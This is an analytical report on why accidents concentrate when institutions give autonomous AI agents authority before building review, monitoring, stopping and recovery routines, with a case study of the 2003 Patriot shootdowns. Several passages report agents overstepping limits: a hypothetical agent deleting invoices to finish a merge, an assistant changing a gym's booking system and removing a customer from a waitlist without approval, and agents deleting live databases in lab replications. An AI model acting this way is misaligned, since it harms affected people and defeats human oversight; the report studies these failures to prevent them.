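# Where accidents concentrate when institutions adopt autonomous AI agents before building supporting routines

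## Agents, routines and accident rates

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and uses the results to decide what to do next. Companies and public agencies now let agents run commands on servers, edit records and send payments. Institutions often grant this authority before settling what the agent may access, who checks its changes, who monitors it, how to stop it and how to undo its actions. Earlier automation, from missile batteries to hospital software, raised the same worry. Evidence can in principle show whether granting authority first produces accidents of a recognizable kind, and which preparations make them rarer.

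### From advice to action

A chatbot answers and then waits. An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until the task is done or the agent needs a person. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

Suppose a company has 40,000 customer records, many of them duplicates, and a manager asks an AI model how to tidy them. The model might propose merging any two records that share an email address. A colleague reads the suggestion, remembers that couples often share one, and rejects it before any record changes. Now suppose the manager instead gives the model a login to the database and tells it to do the job. It picks the same rule, but nobody reviews the rule before the model merges 3,000 pairs. When unpaid invoices block some merges, the model deletes the invoices and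 carries on. Advisory tools also do harm when people follow bad advice, but someone has to carry the advice out, which gives the organization a chance to notice the mistake.

Real cases can be just as mundane. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the national cyber security and signals intelligence agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal.

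The same model can be harmless in one office and dangerous in another, because the damage an agent can do depends partly on how the institution sets it up. Anthropic counts four components of an agent: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails it operates under), the tools, and the environment in which it runs. The deploying institution usually has a large say over the last three. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes which tools an agent has from how far it works without its user, two settings that people tend to conflate. In the database example, the manager expands the agent's tools by adding permission to delete, and lets it work more independently by asking for one report at the end instead of approving each batch. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) coded 695 documented incidents and concluded that what people can know,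 see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model.

### Supporting routines

A supporting routine is a repeated, assigned organizational practice that keeps a system's use safe, such as reviewing changes, testing backups or staffing a watch. The idea comes from organization theory. Michigan State University's *Organizational Routines* gives the standard definition: repetitive, recognizable patterns of action in which several people depend on one another. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, in *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, add that a routine aims at a task, follows a sequence and recurs until people are familiar with it. They would not normally call something an organization did once a routine. They also cite the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who held that organizations "remember by doing". If one engineer restored a backup three years ago, the company has an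 anecdote; if a team restores one every month, it has a routine. (Know-how of this sort is part of what scholars call organizational capital, which together with money makes up an institution's adoption capacity in Michael Horowitz's theory.)

For the customer database, a careful company would have at least these in place before the agent gets its login:

- Someone issues credentials for this job only. The agent can read and merge customer records, cannot touch invoices, and loses access when the job ends.
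- The agent does the whole job on a test copy first, and a person compares the result with the original.
- A second person approves any batch of deletions in the live database.
- A named employee reads the log of the agent's actions the same day, without waiting for a complaint.
- The staff on duty know how to halt the agent and have practised it.
- The team regularly restores the backup to a spare machine to see whether it works.

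Most of these have close counterparts in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend minimum privileges, testing in a sealed-off environment, live monitoring, a way to interrupt the agent, and human approval before actions such as deleting critical records. They add that people, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

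Approval is probably the easiest of these to erode. Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. They were still supervising the agent, but had moved from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong. That is reasonable for work that a person can redo, but much less so for deletions.

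*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and that some actions leave none. A backup can restore records that an agent has merged, but it can't unsend 3,000 emails telling customers that their accounts are closed. For actions like that, nearly all the protection has to come beforehand, from permissions and approval. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests that government bodies provide for human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions.

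### Judging a deployment before anything goes wrong

Premature deployment means giving a system authority to act before the routines its use depends on exist or work. It must be possible to judge whether a deployment is premature before the agent is given access, because after almost any accident an investigator can name some practice that would have prevented it. If that were enough to make the deployment premature, premature deployments would lead to accidents by definition, and the link between the two could not be tested.

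Nuclear facilities offer a working model in their readiness reviews. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026) sets rules for these reviews, whose final report must conclude whether a facility can start or restart safely. EFCOG, an association of the department's contractors, defines an operational readiness review as a documented, performance-based examination of equipment, personnel, procedures and management controls. The performance-based requirement is the useful part, because written procedures alone do not satisfy it. A 2025 order of the same title, which covers reviews by the department's Office of Nuclear Energy, also has reviewers verify that safety systems are effective and that the facility has properly implemented its documented safety basis.

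A simpler version of a nuclear review works for an agent that merges customer records. The company lists the actions that the agent's login permits, names the routine that would catch or reverse a mistake in each, and has someone demonstrate that routine. If the backup does not restore, or nobody can say who reads the log, the deployment is premature, even if the agent then merges every record correctly. If every demonstration succeeds and the agent still damages the table, the company has had an accident without a premature deployment. The claim that premature deployment causes accidents can be tested only if both outcomes are possible.

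The six agencies' guidance ends with 18 cyber security prerequisites for adopting agents. If an organization had to meet all of them, nearly any deployment would count as premature, and the label would not help distinguish between deployments. The definition therefore refers to the routines that a particular use depends on. A company may be ready for an agent that reads records but not for one that deletes them. The agencies' advice to widen access and autonomy in phases follows the same reasoning.

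A routine may fail the test because it is absent, as when a company has never made backups, or because it exists only on paper. The second kind of failure occurred at GitLab, a company that hosts software code, in January 2017, with no AI agent involved. According to GitLab (2017), an engineer deleted data on the wrong database server and stopped the command a second or two later, when about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes were left. GitLab had scheduled regular backups, but they appeared to be producing files of only a few bytes. By luck, the same engineer had taken a separate snapshot by hand about six hours earlier, for other work. *Designing routines* (Pentland and Feldman, 2008) had already drawn the general lesson from a failed software implementation that people design artifacts, such as software or written procedures, and hope that the pattern of action will follow.

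Finally, a routine may work and still not cover the new system. Suppose a company has for years had a second engineer review every change to its software. An agent that edits records directly through its database login never triggers that review. Similarly, a nightly backup may be adequate when a careless employee might spoil 50 records between backups, but not when an agent can spoil all 40,000. The six agencies warn that governance designed for human actors does not always carry over to agents. This gap is probably the hardest to see in advance, because the staff have good evidence that their routine works and would truthfully tell a survey that the company reviews its changes.

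### Counts and rates

A count is the number of accidents in some period. Exposure is the amount of use in which they could have happened: flight hours for a drone, orders for a trading system, sessions for an agent. The rate is the count divided by the exposure, so that

accidents = exposure × rate.

Suppose agents run 10,000 sessions in one year and cause 2 accidents per 1,000 sessions, or 20 accidents in total. The next year, use grows tenfold to 100,000 sessions, and the rate halves to 1 per 1,000. Accidents rise fivefold to 100, so someone reading the news would conclude that things had got worse. But each session is half as dangerous, which is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to start one.

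Growth on this scale is plausible. *Data Insights*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the growth in computing capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity is only a proxy for use, but if use grew as fast, the accident rate would have to fall by 78% to keep the number of accidents level.

Accident rates also depend on the unit used. Anthropic studied 998,481 tool calls, meaning single actions such as running a command, and classed 0.8% of them, about 8,000, as apparently irreversible. A rate per tool call makes a long job look safe, because one disastrous deletion is counted alongside hundreds of harmless file reads. A rate per session would be more informative, but Anthropic has no reliable way to group other companies' calls into sessions, so even the model's supplier can measure exposure only in part.

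A rate is easier to get in the laboratory. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, among them the deletion of a live database. They gave each rebuild a matched control that lacked only the cause the report had blamed. In one version, for instance, a program's tests use the live database, and in the other they use a temporary one. The researchers then measured, for each model,

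τ = P(harm, with the hazard present) − P(harm, with the hazard removed).

Agents built on five current models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. So τ was at least about 17 percentage points for every model, which is a large effect. These are rates for sessions in which someone has already left the hazard lying there, though, and they do not tell us how often institutions do so. Leaving other causes aside, the number of accidents outside the laboratory is

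sessions × share of sessions with a hazard × chance of harm given the hazard.

If 1% of 100,000 sessions contain a hazard, and each hazard has a 25% chance of causing harm, the expected number of accidents is 250. A more careful model lowers the chance that a hazard causes harm. An institution that keeps test data apart from live data lowers the share of sessions that contain a hazard, whichever model it uses.

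Accidents are concentrated in one group of agents if that group's share of accidents exceeds its share of activity. Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. If the other 20% of calls produced 20% of accidents, there would be no concentration, however many accidents that was. If those calls produced 60% of accidents, their accident rate would be six times that of the rest (60/20 divided by 40/80). Even then, the safeguards might not explain the difference, since institutions that restrict permissions may also hire better engineers or give agents easier work.

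Public records rarely allow this calculation. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies because they rely on media coverage. Late news coverage can also split one event into several entries, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out about the OECD's monitor. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that the databases lack activity logs, system details and information about tools, which one would need to tell whether a routine was missing. Wang and colleagues, who coded the 695 incidents, therefore do not treat their counts as a measure of how common each failure is in use.

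The question therefore has two parts that need different evidence. The first part is which failures follow when institutions give agents authority before building routines. Answering it means checking whether the accidents share a feature, such as an unrestricted permission or an untested backup, that is less common where the routines were working. A few detailed case histories can show how such a failure unfolds, but not how often it happens. The second part is which routines lower the accident rate. This requires comparing institutions with and without a given routine, or one institution before and after adopting it, and measuring exposure on both sides of the comparison.

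## What theories of adoption predict about accidents

Political scientists and economists have long asked why some organizations get so much more than others out of the same technology. Their answers concern what an organization needs besides the technology and how long that takes to build, so they bear on accidents even though these researchers were not studying them.

### Who adopts, and when

The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) to explain how major military innovations, meaning large changes in how leading militaries fight, spread. He argues that their spread depends on two requirements, financial intensity and organizational capital. Financial intensity depends mainly on the cost of each unit, and is lower when the technology also has civilian uses. Horowitz describes organizational capital as a "virtual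 stockpile of change assets" held in a military's doctrine, education and training. In the theory, a state adopts an innovation successfully if its financial resources and organizational capital exceed what the innovation demands.

Organizational capital does not appear in any budget, so Horowitz uses three stand-ins for it. *Book Review*, a critical essay in the Yale Review of International Studies, describes how Horowitz measures each:

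- Critical task focus is how narrowly an organization defines its job, which Horowitz judges from internal documents. The U.S. Marines define theirs more broadly than the Army does, which should make it easier for them to absorb something new.
- Experimentation is how much the organization commits to trying out disruptive ideas. Horowitz takes this from budget data.
- Organizational age is the time since the state last changed regime or lost a major war. Horowitz expects older organizations to be more rigid.

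The history of the aircraft carrier shows that money and hardware are not enough to adopt a new technology. Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the British invented the carrier in 1918 but first saw it as a source of spotter planes for their battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used it as a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed.

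Horowitz was explaining who adopts an innovation, when, and how that shifts the balance of power. In his theory, a navy fails if it never learns to use its carriers in battle, so a navy could lose aircraft at a very high rate and still count as an adopter.

Applying the theory to safety also raises a tension, because supporting routines are supposed to help, but existing routines can get in the way. In CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), an interview on a Washington think tank's blog, Horowitz said that routines built for an earlier technology can become a "virtual albatross" that holds an organization back. Routines can both help and hinder the same institution. An old hospital, for example, may be slow to rethink how its doctors work but much better than a start-up at checking changes to its records system.

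Horowitz treated suicide bombing as an innovation that costs little but requires major organizational change. In data on 233 terrorist groups, he found that younger groups were more likely to adopt it. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, objected that he had measured every group's age up to 2006, even if the group had lasted only a year. They also noted that 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the September 11 attacks, so the result might reflect when the groups formed rather than how flexible they were. When they controlled for how mechanized each group's enemy was, the key organizational variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. They still accept that organizational limits slow the spread of other innovations, such as drones.

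The *Book Review* notes that Horowitz never quite defines organizational capital, which makes it easy to conclude that a state had enough of it just because the state succeeded. It would be the same mistake to conclude that an institution had weak routines just because it had an accident.

Horowitz thinks the theory needs adapting before it fits AI, which is an enabling technology like electricity rather than a specific innovation. Its claim that commercial technology spreads faster than purely military technology still seems to apply, since algorithms, once developed, are software that others can adopt more easily. Most navies that are unprepared to operate an aircraft carrier can't afford one. An AI agent can cost as little as a subscription, so price no longer excludes institutions that lack organizational capital, and more of them will presumably try to use one.

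Magula's *The Innovation Gamble* (2026) provides some evidence on what happens after adoption. It compares eight peacetime military innovations, including German and British tank warfare between the world wars. Organizations that tested a concept before committing to it, and controlled the parts of the force that had to change together, kept their innovations. Those that skipped testing or divided authority were more likely to implement changes and later reject them. Eight cases are few, and wasting money on a doctrine is different from having an accident, but the pattern, which concerns whether testing comes before commitment, held in all eight.

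### Know-how as capital

In their classic 1980 account, the economists Edward Prescott and Michael Visscher described organizational capital as information a firm gains by operating, about which workers suit which tasks and which work well together. They counted this information as an asset because it lets the firm produce more with the same people and machines. The firm produces it alongside its ordinary output, so it cannot acquire it in advance, and growing too fast is costly. The economists Nelson and Winter located a firm's know-how in its routines, which fade without use. In both accounts, a firm needs time in operation to build this knowledge.

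National statistics mostly miss this kind of investment. Suppose a company spends a year retraining its staff around new software. The wages count as costs, but the know-how does not count as output, so the company looks less productive than it is. Later the know-how helps to produce goods that statisticians do count, while nobody records it as an input, and the company looks more productive than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named the pattern after its shape. Syverson (2022), in slides with the same title, reduces it to one equation:

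g(true) = (1 − η) × g(measured) + η × (g(I) − g(K))

The left side is true productivity growth, and g(measured) is productivity growth according to the statistics. η is the share of total output that goes into intangible investment such as retraining, g(I) is the growth of that investment, and g(K) is the growth of the capital stock. (The equation assumes that the stocks of intangible and ordinary capital grow at the same rate.)

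Suppose η is 5%, measured productivity grows by 1% a year, intangible investment by 25% and capital by 5%. True growth is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%, nearly double the measured rate. Suppose that some years later, after the retraining boom, measured growth is still 1%, but intangible investment grows by 2% and capital by 8%. True growth is then 0.95 × 1% − 0.05 × 6%, or 0.65%, so the measured rate is too high.

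The intangible investments that accompany computers can be large. Syverson cites an estimate that each dollar of computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of a firm's market value, with a standard error of $4. Investors were presumably paying for the reorganized work around the computers, though successful firms may also just buy more computers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the level of U.S. productivity in late 2017 was 15.9% above the official measure when the intangibles tied to hardware and software are counted.

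In this model, the early dip in productivity comes from companies that do make the investment. They look unproductive because their people spend time building know-how that nobody counts. A company that bought the software but skipped the retraining would show no such dip and would look efficient, at least until something went wrong. The dip therefore doesn't show when accidents happen.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found an initial productivity loss among manufacturers that adopted AI. They worked with the U.S. Census Bureau to survey manufacturers' use of AI in 2017 and 2021, and matched the answers to performance data. Productivity was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation of additional AI use. A second method, meant to separate the effect of AI from differences between plants that adopt it and those that don't, gave a loss of about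 44%, but only for businesses whose decision to adopt depended on AI expertise. Stocks of half-finished goods also grew, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of costly adjustment on the factory floor. Early adopters that survived grew faster later, on average.

Older plants accounted for much of the loss. Many had abandoned structured management practices, of the kind "lean" manufacturers use, which had previously made them more productive. These practices are the closest thing in the study to supporting routines. Dropping them explained roughly half of the older plants' productivity loss, though an April 2025 version of the paper put it at one-third, so the share is not settled. Adoption may therefore outpace the development of new routines and also coincide with the loss of old ones.

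This evidence is indirect. The researchers measured productivity, not accidents, and their definition of AI includes any system that learns about its environment and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Plants also don't adopt AI at random. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), the same team reports that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. Larger plants and those with structured production management were more likely to use it, so the plants with the best routines may have had the most to lose.

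### From slow routines to early accidents

The prediction about accidents takes four steps:

1. An institution can grant authority in an afternoon, by giving an agent a login.
2. The supporting routines take longer, because people have to work them out and practise them on the new system.
3. In the meantime, mistakes that a routine would have caught go through.
4. Accidents per unit of use should therefore be most frequent soon after the grant of authority, and should involve the routines that are missing.

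This is an inference that neither Horowitz nor the economists draw, and its steps can fail. An institution might already have a suitable routine, or borrow one from its supplier. Staff may also watch a new tool closely and relax later, as experienced users of Claude Code do when they stop approving each action. According to SMA's *Speaker Session Summary* (2020), from a U.S. defense research program, Horowitz described a similar sequence, in which people are first excited about a new technology, then trust it too little, and then become overconfident in it. Horowitz's examples of overconfidence included the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. If overconfidence is the main danger, accidents should become more frequent after a quiet start.

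"Early" has to mean early in the use of a particular power. An institution that has run an agent safely for two years is still a beginner with deletion when it first lets the agent delete records.

A learning curve makes the prediction precise enough to do arithmetic with. Engineers have used the following form since the 1930s for the falling labor cost of building aircraft:

r = r0 × (E/E0)^−b

For accidents, E is the institution's cumulative exposure, such as the total number of agent sessions it has run, and r is the accident rate at that exposure. The starting exposure is E0, the accident rate at that point is r0, and b is the speed of learning. If b is 0.3, each doubling of exposure cuts the rate by about 19%, and a tenfold increase halves it.

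Suppose an institution runs 10,000 sessions in its first year and has 2 accidents per 1,000 sessions. The table covers four years, with use either holding steady or doubling each year. Accident rates are per 1,000 sessions and, for simplicity, are calculated from the institution's experience at the end of each year.

| Year | Steady use: sessions | Rate | Accidents | Doubling use: sessions | Rate | Accidents |
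|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.00 | 20 | 10,000 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1.62 | 16 | 20,000 | 1.44 | 29 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1.44 | 14 | 40,000 | 1.12 | 45 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1.32 | 13 | 80,000 | 0.89 | 71 |

The institution that expands learns faster and has more accidents. In general,

growth of accidents = growth of use − b × growth of cumulative use,

so the count rises whenever use grows more than b times as fast as experience. When use keeps growing by the same percentage, cumulative use ends up growing by that percentage too, and the count rises for as long as b is below 1. If use grew 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity for agents has, then with b at 0.3 the accident rate would fall by 37% a year and the number of accidents would almost triple.

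The formula describes one institution, and the average accident rate across an industry can fall more slowly. If the number of adopting institutions doubles every year and none drops out, half of them are always in their first year, so the average might hardly fall even though every institution is learning.

If routines form only through practice, no institution can have them on the first day, and every deployment is premature. Institutions can address this by practising where mistakes do little harm. They can first rehearse on a test copy, which lowers r0 to the extent that the copy resembles the production system, the live system that customers, patients or staff depend on. They can then use a staged release, introducing the agent to a small part of the production system and widening its use only if nothing goes wrong. This keeps exposure low while the accident rate is high. Careful preparation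 should therefore lower the accident rate from the start, which is distinct from speeding up improvement afterwards.

### Six control points

Comparing a missile battery with a coding agent requires a fixed list of places where a routine can be missing. The following scheme is this report's own, and nobody has validated it elsewhere:

- Authority: what the system can do without asking, and who decided that.
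- Local knowledge: whether the system, or whoever configured it, has the facts peculiar to the site, for instance that couples in the customer database often share an email address.
- Release: whether new versions and settings pass through change control, meaning rules for who may alter a live system, after which checks and with whose approval.
- Supervision: whether somebody with enough time and information is watching, and would recognize a mistake.
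- Stopping: whether the people on duty can halt the system before the damage spreads, and know how.
- Recovery: whether the institution can get back to a safe state, and has shown that it can.

An institution can have a working routine at one point but not at another. In GitLab's 2017 accident, an engineer stopped the deletion within seconds, but the scheduled backups were useless for recovery. In other cases the record may not cover a point, which isn't evidence that the routine was missing.

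Several findings would count against the prediction. The most direct would be that institutions that had demonstrated their routines beforehand had as many accidents per session, on similar work, as those that had not. Another would be that accident rates fell everywhere whenever a supplier released a better model, regardless of each institution's experience, since the model would then be responsible for the improvement. If rates rose after years with few accidents, that would point to complacency. And if serious accidents regularly happened with all six points in working order, missing routines could not be the main problem.

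### Rival explanations

Some scholars doubt that routines can prevent the worst accidents. Normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, holds that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that operators can't easily foresee or follow. Tight coupling means that one event triggers the next with little time to intervene. Operators need discretion to handle complexity on the spot, but tight coupling requires central control so that people act fast and in concert, and an organization cannot fully provide both. An extra safeguard may even make accidents more likely, since it is one more part that can interact with the others.

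Researchers who study high-reliability organizations answer that some institutions, such as the U.S. Navy with its nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines, run hazardous technology for years with excellent safety records. They credit deference to people with expertise, a determination to learn from failures, and authority that can shift between headquarters and the front line. Their explanation is fairly close to the case for supporting routines, but they focus much more on how an organization behaves throughout a system's operation than on whether it was ready when it switched the system on.

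The political scientist Jeffrey Ding places the cause even earlier. In *Machine Failing*, he argues that both schools look mainly at what happens after a military has fielded its software, although contractors and procurement officials may have made the decisive choices years or decades before. He calls his alternative software development lifecycle theory, and uses it mainly to criticize the "waterfall" model, in which a contractor fixes the requirements first, then designs, builds and tests the software, and hears from users only near the end. Ding argues that this leads to accidents in three ways. The screens and controls confuse operators under stress. Developers never learn how people will use the system, so hazards stay hidden. And when operators do report a hazard, changing the design is too slow and expensive.

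The four explanations lead one to look for different things in the record of an accident:

| Explanation | When the decisive failure occurs | Telling evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Premature deployment | When the institution grants authority | A routine that the use depended on did not exist or work, and similar institutions that had it did better |
| Normal accidents | At no single moment | Working parts and safeguards interacted in a way nobody had foreseen |
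| High-reliability theory | During operation | Training, attention or deference to expertise had lapsed |
| Software development lifecycle theory | During design, often years earlier | Users knew of the hazard, or would have found it, but could not get the design changed |

The evidence often fits several rows. On July 3, 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might.

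A normal accidents theorist can point to a reconstruction in which Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and attached the old one to a U.S. Navy plane that was landing on a carrier. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have heard about the wrong aircraft. A high-reliability theorist would point to a tactical officer who was uncomfortable with computers and, according to a colleague, stuck notes on the screen. Ding points to the mid-1970s, when Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, argued unsuccessfully for a display that would show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. The crew had to compare successive readings in their heads or on scratch pads. Premature deployment could also explain the accident, since the General Accounting Office, which audits the U.S. government for Congress, had found many limitations in how the Navy tested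 Aegis.

Ding handles the overlap by looking for evidence that only one theory predicts, such as a known hazard that more training could not have fixed. The same approach works for AI agents. If one supplier's agent makes the same kind of deletion at well-prepared and badly prepared companies alike, the design is probably at fault. If the deletions happen mostly at companies where nobody restricted the agent's login, the companies' routines matter more, even though a better design might also have protected them.

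### Hindsight bias

We should be suspicious of how easily we can find four plausible explanations for one disaster once we know what happened. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in the 1970s by having people read about a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces. Those he told that a particular outcome had occurred judged it to have been more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

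Accident investigators face a version of this that would persist even if they had perfect judgment. Suppose each of the six control points is deficient in 30% of ordinary deployments, independently of the others. The share of deployments with at least one deficiency is then

1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88%.

So an investigator who visited institutions at random, rather than after an accident, would find a missing routine at nearly nine out of ten. Finding one after every accident would therefore barely count as evidence, and the evidence is weaker still because the investigator has six points to choose from.

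A prediction about one routine is much more informative. Suppose backups fail to restore in 30% of all deployments, but in 80% of those that suffer serious data loss. If the deployments are otherwise alike, those with failing backups are about nine times as likely to suffer serious data loss as the rest (80/30 divided by 20/70). But accident reports do not contain the 30% figure, which comes from looking at institutions where nothing happened.

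Evidence of a weakness is much more useful if someone recorded it before the accident. The General Accounting Office published its criticism of Aegis testing three weeks after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, but its staff had done their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, months before the shootdown. They had also examined the testing of five other systems, which helps in judging whether the Aegis program had been unusually careless or typical.

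## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the U.S. Army's Patriot air defense batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Eleven years earlier, a psychologist working for the Army had warned in writing against relying on the mode in which Patriot fires by itself.

### How a battery decided to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for the crew. When the radar picks up an object, the software classifies it from its flight path and other characteristics, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). A reply to an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF) also helps identify an aircraft as friendly. Allied aircraft in Iraq could reply in an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted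 one, Mode 4.

What the crew could do next depended on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot picked out a target and waited for an operator to authorize the shot. In automatic mode, it fired unless an operator stopped it. In either mode the crew could abort a missile in flight. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators could influence the software's decisions along the way. (John Hawley is the psychologist who gave the warning, and had studied Patriot since the late 1970s.)

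Patriot's designers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more things to confuse with a missile, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and the Army was very pleased with the system. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University study. Hawley writes that the Army also reduced its crews' experience and training after the Gulf War.

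### Eleven days

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it, got no IFF (identification friend or foe) reply and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men on board. Their rules of engagement permitted this as self-defense. The board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

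*Machine Failing* recounts that on March 25, a Patriot battery's radar was tracking an American F-16 when the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, killing no one.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned them to ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, but its seeker found a U.S. Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* places the jet on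 a bombing run near Karbala.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since there is often no time to ask before a ballistic missile hits. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

Investigators differed on how much to blame the soldiers. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence in the Tornado case. In the F/A-18 case, the command's investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, though the public summary gave no details. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that an obvious example of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them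 to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days. Adding the two shootdowns gives Hawley's figure of two wrong engagements out of 11, or 18%. (*Machine Failing* gives three out of 12 because it includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire.) There was about one wrong engagement per 20,000 sorties. That rate is useful to a pilot, but a commander deciding whether to leave the launchers in automatic also needs the 18% figure, which measures how often a launch was a mistake.

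### Four causes

Both shootdowns began with a misclassification, but the causes differed. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The British board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display, and the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. In the F/A-18 case, according to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could generate false missile tracks.

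Better links to other sensors might have exposed the mistakes. The battery that hit the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, and could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board suspected that the missing equipment was also why the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, though it is unclear how much those codes would have helped if the Tornado's IFF had lost all power. The Defense Science Board found that the problem was widespread. Patriot batteries, Aegis warships and AWACS radar planes did not reliably share tracks or match them up, and a battery could be "very much alone".

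Training made crews less likely to question the software. The Army taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it drilled them on generic threats rather than false alarms. Even so, a reporter embedded with a Patriot unit described operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real, in an account that the AI Incident Database reproduces. According to Hawley, the Army began teaching crews how to query the system and confirm or reject a classification only after the shootdowns.

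Trusting the software makes sense in a heavy missile attack, but the Defense Science Board objected that Iraq was nothing like one. There were over 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile. Suppose the software recognizes every real missile and mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. In 41,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. If the enemy had fired 400 missiles instead, only about 1% of its alarms would be false, so a crew trained for that kind of war would be badly prepared for Iraq.

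The Army also had warnings that it did not act on. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. *Machine Failing* cites the defense analyst Paul Scharre's finding that operational tests had identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor told trainees about it. A member of the Army's investigating team later said that Hawley's 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is the only source for that remark, and he concedes that specialists can predict the kinds of error an automated system will produce much better than their number or timing. The test findings are stronger evidence because they concern the same fault. However, nobody has counted the weapons that drew similar warnings and never had an accident.

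### The six control points

| Control point | Tornado, March 23 | F/A-18, April 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Crew could fire in self-defense on the software's classification | Automatic mode; readying a launcher was enough to fire it |
| Local knowledge | Missile criteria not adapted to Iraq; Mode 1 codes not loaded | Software took radar interference for a missile |
| Release | Army fielded the system with known identification faults | Commanders improvised the standby procedure during the war |
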